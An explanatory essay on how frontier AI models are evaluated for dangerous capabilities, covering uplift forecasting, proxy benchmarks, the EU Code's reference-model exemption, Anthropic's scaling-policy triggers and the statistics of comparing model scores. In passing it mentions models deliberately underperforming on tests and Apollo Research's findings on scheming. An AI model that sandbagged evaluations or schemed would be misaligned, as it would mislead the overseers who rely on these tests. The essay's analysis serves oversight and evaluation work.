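Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the predicted change in uplift for each additional point on that benchmark. If β for a virology test were 0.02, a model that scored 10 points higher would have a predicted uplift 0.2 higher. Researchers would estimate the coefficients from calibration pairs, which are models tested both on the benchmarks and in a trial with people.

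Very few of these pairs exist. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, of which only five give an uplift ratio. Most of the ratios come from Anthropic's trials of its own models:

| Model | Planning task, first report | Planning task, second report | Reconstructing a virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 1.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 2.5 | 1.82 |
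| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 1.97 |

In the last column, uplift rises with each more capable model, which gives the proposal some support. But Sonnet 3.7 has ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 on what Vaccaro and colleagues describe as the same planning task. That gap is three times the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 in the second report. Anyone fitting a regression to such data could easily mistake differences between trials for differences between models.

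Even the column with the most models has only three. With two benchmarks and a constant, a regression can fit any three results exactly, so a perfect fit wouldn't show that the regression works. To test the regression, researchers would need trials of many models with the same task, similar participants and the same tools for the comparison group. Twenty trials as large as the laboratory one would require about 3,000 participants. Researchers could save some effort by testing several models against one comparison group.

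The ratio is also unstable when few people succeed without AI. In the laboratory trial, one more success in the AI group would have raised U from 0.79 to 0.99. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model gives people an entirely new ability, but in a small trial it may happen by chance. If each person has a 5 percent chance of success without AI, a group of eight will have no successes about two-thirds of the time.

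Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly want trials to be large enough to detect the smallest uplift that would be a concern, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. By that standard, the laboratory trial was more informative than its non-significant result suggests. Its interval for the core sequence ends at 2.62, which is fairly good evidence that those models did not make those novices five times as likely to finish. But a twofold increase could also be a concern if many people tried.

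Even with enough data, the regression would assume that models with the same benchmark scores give the same uplift, which is Prentice's condition applied to AI models. But one model might explain its answers to a beginner more clearly than another with the same scores. A new frontier model would also often score higher than any model in the data, so its predicted uplift would be an extrapolation.

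Vaccaro and colleagues intend the forecasts mainly for minor new versions. They would still run trials with people as spot checks and on models whose forecast uplift crosses a threshold. This is reasonable if some of the spot checks cover models with low forecasts. Otherwise, researchers would never discover that the regression had missed a dangerous model.

The trials themselves would still need harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. To choose them, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by 18 numbers, such as how much expertise or biology it requires, and calculating a similarity S between the harmless task and the dangerous one. They estimate the chance that the harmless task is a valid stand-in as

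P = 1/(1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁S))).

With their illustrative coefficients, 0.75 and 1.59, a similarity of 0.78 gives a probability of 88 percent. But a similarity of zero would still give 68 percent, so these coefficients are no use for a real decision. They also set a low standard for validity, a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, which means that uplift on one accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in uplift on the other. Elsewhere in the paper they ask for 25 percent of the variation, a much better minimum. With either standard, researchers could check the correlation only on tasks safe enough to run, and would have to extrapolate to the most dangerous ones.

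### Harmless questions about hazardous subjects

Evaluators don't need human participants when they are testing only a model's knowledge. The most direct method would be to ask the model realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) knew of no such benchmark when they wrote *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, and publishing one could help attackers. They therefore used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security.

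Harmless questions have the advantage that models rarely refuse to answer them. Dombrowski and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that a model gave to the options A, B, C and D and counted the most likely one as its answer, so they got an answer even when the model would have refused. Separately, they measured how often the model complied with dangerous requests. They then multiplied the two:

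effective dangerous capability = accuracy on harmless questions × compliance with dangerous requests.

A model that gets 80 percent of the harmless questions right and complies with half of the dangerous requests would score 0.40. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that such a score may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. If this model would get only 60 percent of the dangerous questions right, its score should be 0.30.

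This bias would make the score safer to use as an upper bound, but other errors could make the score too low. The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to comply whether or not it knows the answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 percent of dangerous questions and complies with 50 percent of them. It might comply only with questions it can answer, giving useful help 50 percent of the time, or it might refuse only questions it can answer, giving useful help 30 percent of the time. The formula gives 40 percent in both cases.

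Multiple-choice questions also distort the estimate. A model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of them right by guessing, but a guess is unlikely to help someone who needs a full set of instructions. A developer could measure these errors by privately testing a few models on both the harmless questions and real dangerous ones, then publishing the difference between the two scores but not the questions.

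## Rules that let one AI model's evaluation count for another

No company could repeat a trial like the one with laboratory novices for every model it releases. Developers therefore often assess one reference model thoroughly, as a surrogate, and test each new model only enough to show that it is no more dangerous than the reference model. The European Union has written rules for when this is acceptable, and companies have looser rules of their own.

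### Appendix 2 of the European Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, specifies four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Normally a developer has to assess each in full before release, with outside evaluators taking part. Under the Code, a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods.

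Appendix 2 offers a lighter route, but the developer first needs a "safe reference model" that meets three conditions. First, the model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and had its report reach the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has its parameters and all the other information needed for a full assessment. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

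The developer then compares the new model with the reference model. The new one counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general capability and of skills relevant to the risk.
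3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability if it does not materially increase the risk. The benchmarks may be light, but they must meet the Code's general standards for evaluations, including good elicitation. The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The Code gives no figure for this margin.

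A model gains this status for one risk at a time, so it could qualify for the risk of biological weapons and still need a full assessment for hacking. For each risk where it qualifies, the developer does not have to use outside evaluators before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the developer may also be exempt from publishing a summary of the report. The developer must still explain to the AI Office how both models meet the criteria.

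If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That is a long time if the reference model lost its status because somebody found it to be dangerous, but the developer's other duties continue during that period. A developer that learns its case for a model's safety no longer holds must update its report within a reasonable time, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

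The rule also limits how far capabilities can drift. If each new model could use the previous one as its reference and scored 2 points higher, a gain small enough to disregard, the fifth new model would score 10 points above the last fully tested model. The Code seems to prevent this, because a reference model released since July 2025 must itself have completed the full assessment. A developer might argue that a model completes the assessment even if it uses the exemptions, and the text does not explicitly rule this out.

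### What a lower score proves

Suppose the reference model answers 124 of 200 questions correctly (62 percent) and the new model 120 (60 percent). The new model seems to meet the benchmark condition. But if we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 200] ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the true difference runs from 11.6 points in the reference model's favour to 7.6 points in the new model's favour. The lower score is therefore weak evidence of lower capability. A new model that was really 5 points better would still score no higher than the reference model about 16 percent of the time.

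Developers can do much better by giving both models the same 200 questions and comparing the answers one by one. If the questions happen to be easy, both scores rise, and most of that luck cancels out in the difference. Only the questions on which the models disagree matter. If b is the number that only the new model gets right, c the number that only the reference model gets right, and n the total, the standard error is

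√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

In the example, c is always 4 more than b. The interval depends on how often the models disagree:

| Questions on which only one model is right | 95% interval for the new model's advantage |
|---|---|
| 20 | −6.4 to +2.4 points |
| 60 | −9.6 to +5.6 points |
| 95 (as expected if the models' answers were unrelated) | −11.6 to +7.6 points |

Two models from the same family will often fail the same questions, so the first row may be realistic for them. In that case, a new model that was truly 5 points better would score no higher than the old one only about 2 percent of the time. A developer would need about 960 questions to rule out any advantage at the observed gap of 2 points if the models disagreed on a tenth of the questions, but nearly 4,600 with independent samples.

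One way to apply the Code's safety margin would be to set a tolerable difference in advance, such as 3 points, and require the whole interval to lie below it. The new model would pass with 20 disagreements and fail with 60. This is stricter than comparing two scores, and it rewards developers for running larger tests. If only the higher score mattered, a small test would help a developer whose new model is slightly more capable, because that model would be more likely to score below the other by chance.

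Requiring the new model to score lower on every benchmark, with no tolerance, would be impractical. If a developer compared two equally good models on ten unrelated benchmarks, the new one would almost certainly score higher on at least one.

Adding questions does not fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the new model answered 120 of the 200 questions correctly and refused 20. It would score 60 percent, below the 62 percent of a reference model that refused none, even though it answered 67 percent of the questions it attempted correctly. Claude Mythos 5's virology score was similarly misleading. It was lower than Mythos Preview's because Mythos 5's answers were shorter.

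### Anthropic's triggers for a new assessment

Anthropic's policy used to specify how much a model could improve before it needed a new assessment. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Below both limits, the policy required no further testing, although a senior official could still order it.

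Effective compute combines the size of a training run with improvements in method. It has risen fourfold if a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute. A company could achieve this by doubling the compute and finding a method that gets twice as much from each operation. With the exponents used earlier to illustrate scaling laws, a fourfold rise removes about 19 percent of the loss that training can still remove. As in those examples, a smooth fall in loss can hide a sharp rise in a particular skill.

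Comparing each new model with the last fully assessed model, rather than the last release, prevents small increases from adding up without a new comprehensive assessment. If one release doubles effective compute and the next multiplies it by 1.9, the total increase is 3.8-fold and neither release needs a comprehensive assessment. A third release that multiplies compute by another 1.5 needs one, because the total increase is then 5.7-fold.

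The first version of the policy, from 2023, included a safety buffer for the fourfold limit. Tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the danger threshold even after a sixfold rise in effective compute, and the next assessment was due after a fourfold rise. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold figure and kept the fourfold trigger, relying on informal forecasts of how much models would improve between assessments. Without the buffer, there was less reason to think that a threefold rise, which falls below the trigger, was safe.

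Anthropic also extended the time limit from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. The essay *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the new rules as weaker, partly because the company promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due. The longer limit allows capabilities to grow more between assessments, but a rushed assessment with weak elicitation can mislead for as long as it counts for other models. At METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days for recent models, time horizons double in three months and quadruple in six. That trend includes newly pretrained models, so fine-tuning and elicitation alone would probably add less.

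Anthropic had acknowledged that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In a reply in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an employee who worked on the policy said that the under-elicitation was significant but that the models were far enough below the thresholds for the risk to be low. This is a good defence for those models, but it weakens as models approach the thresholds, because an underestimate of the reference model's capabilities is then more likely to matter.

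Anthropic removed the numerical triggers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all of its publicly released models. Between reports, it will publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

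The regular reports are an improvement because they cover a new model even if it meets no trigger. But outsiders could in principle check for a fourfold rise, whereas they cannot check whether Anthropic has applied the new rule correctly, because "significantly" has no numerical definition. The new rule may still improve the company's incentives. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an argument that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because that would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Calling a model significantly more capable now commits the company only to publishing an analysis.

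### Relative capability assessments

Other companies use similar comparisons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls them relative capability assessments. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes two ways such a comparison can justify a release. The new model may be less capable than one the developer judged safe without any safeguards. Or it may be about as capable as a model that specific safeguards made safe, provided the developer gives the new model similar safeguards.

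The Forum recommends prompting both models the same way, checking that neither has seen the questions in training, and comparing them at similar stages of development. Evaluators should also find out whether a low score comes from refusals or from a model deliberately doing badly. These precautions would have revealed the 20 refusals in the invented example.

The Forum puts more weight than Appendix 2 on how close the models are to danger. In the example with independent samples, the new model could be almost 8 points better than the reference model. This uncertainty hardly matters if a model becomes dangerous at a score of about 80, because 62 plus 8 is only 70. But if the danger starts at 65, the comparison is useless because the new model could already be past that score. The Forum accepts that a model far below the threshold can go without an in-depth assessment if it scores only modestly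 higher than its reference. It also notes that many developers may set in advance a performance gain or time limit that triggers fuller testing, however distant the threshold seems.

Appendix 2 requires only that the reference model's risks be acceptable. A model just below a threshold could therefore qualify, and the developer's choice of safety margin would have to make up for the difference. A margin that shrinks as the reference model approaches the threshold would make more sense than a fixed one.

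### Cost and model families

The main argument for these rules is that they let evaluators focus their effort on the models that need it most. The Forum estimates that a relative assessment takes days, while testing for particular dangerous skills can take up to a couple of weeks, and trials with people are too expensive to repeat for every model. A team that tested three models from the same family in turn, at 20 business days each, would need about three months, but little more than one month if it fully tested only the largest and compared the other two with it.

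The number of models also matters. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting for the European Commission had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the duties that apply to such models, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. Most of them will be well behind the frontier by then. Outside evaluators already complain of having only days to test the strongest models, so testing every weaker one in full would be a poor use of their time.

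A larger model can often stand in for a smaller one. If a company trained both on the same data, the larger one usually has lower loss, so it should be at least as good at most tasks. An assessment that finds the larger model safe then gives an upper bound on the smaller one's capabilities.

OpenAI relied on this kind of reasoning when it released its two gpt-oss models. Wallace and colleagues built their worst-case versions from the larger model, so the case for releasing the smaller one depended largely on its being no more capable. That is plausible for biology and hacking. But the smaller model runs on cheaper hardware, so more people can use and retrain it. The Code would require a developer to consider whether that wider access creates a materially different risk.

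The comparison between gpt-oss and o3 was harder to justify on benchmark scores alone. Even with lower scores on every benchmark, gpt-oss would probably have failed the Code's condition about different risk scenarios, because OpenAI can withdraw o3 but not gpt-oss. OpenAI's worst-case training addressed this problem, but it was far more demanding than running light benchmarks.

### Special skills, tendencies and safeguards

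A model can be weaker than another overall but stronger at one dangerous task. A small model trained mainly on genetic sequences might do badly at mathematics and general knowledge but be very useful to someone designing a virus. The Code partly guards against this by also requiring benchmarks for the specific risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may exempt small training runs from assessment, but not models with such specialised training. It also warns that a new kind of ability may need separate testing even if scores fall. For example, a model that can interpret laboratory images might help a novice more than a better-informed model that reads only text.

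Extra training can also change small models more than large ones, as training on mathematical data did with Meta's Llama 3. Similar late training in a dangerous field could narrow the gap between small and large models that the upper bound depends on.

Loss of control is the hardest risk to cover by comparing one model with another, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as on what it can do. In Apollo Research's tests, general capability correlated only 0.41 with scheming. If both scores followed a normal distribution, the less capable of two randomly chosen models would have the higher scheming score 37 percent of the time. Benchmarks specific to the risk might not help much, since Apollo Research's precursor tests also predicted scheming poorly. The Code requires developers to consider known differences in tendencies, but a developer that runs only light benchmarks may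 not discover those differences.

A less capable model can give users more dangerous help than a more capable one if its safeguards are weaker. Suppose a reference model can answer 80 percent of dangerous questions, and its safeguards block 95 percent of all such questions, whether or not the model can answer them. A user then gets a useful answer 4 percent of the time. If the new model can answer only 70 percent but its safeguards block only half, the user gets a useful answer 35 percent of the time, almost nine times as often. Both the Code and the Forum require developers to compare safeguards, and this comparison is at least as important as comparing scores.

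### Checking whether the comparisons work

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on these models since August 2026, but the Code makes it hard for outsiders to see how companies use Appendix 2. A developer sends its justification only to the AI Office, and "similarly safe or safer" status may also free it from publishing a summary. Companies can easily adopt this route because METR (2025) published example wording for safety frameworks under the Code, including a section on similarly safe or safer models. A company that applied the exemption wrongly might escape notice, because the exemption removes the outside evaluators most likely to find the mistake.

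The AI Office could reduce this problem by asking for a full assessment of a few randomly chosen models that had qualified for the exemption. Each would be a calibration pair, with one verdict from the light comparison and one from the full assessment. If 20 such models were all found to be no more dangerous than their references, the 95 percent interval for the rate of missed dangers would still reach 17 percent. With 100 models, it would reach about 4 percent. Developers could start sooner by back-testing on their own records, since they have already run both light benchmarks and full assessments on many older models. They could count how often a model that scored lower than its predecessor was found to be more dangerous, and use the result to set the safety margin that the Code leaves open.
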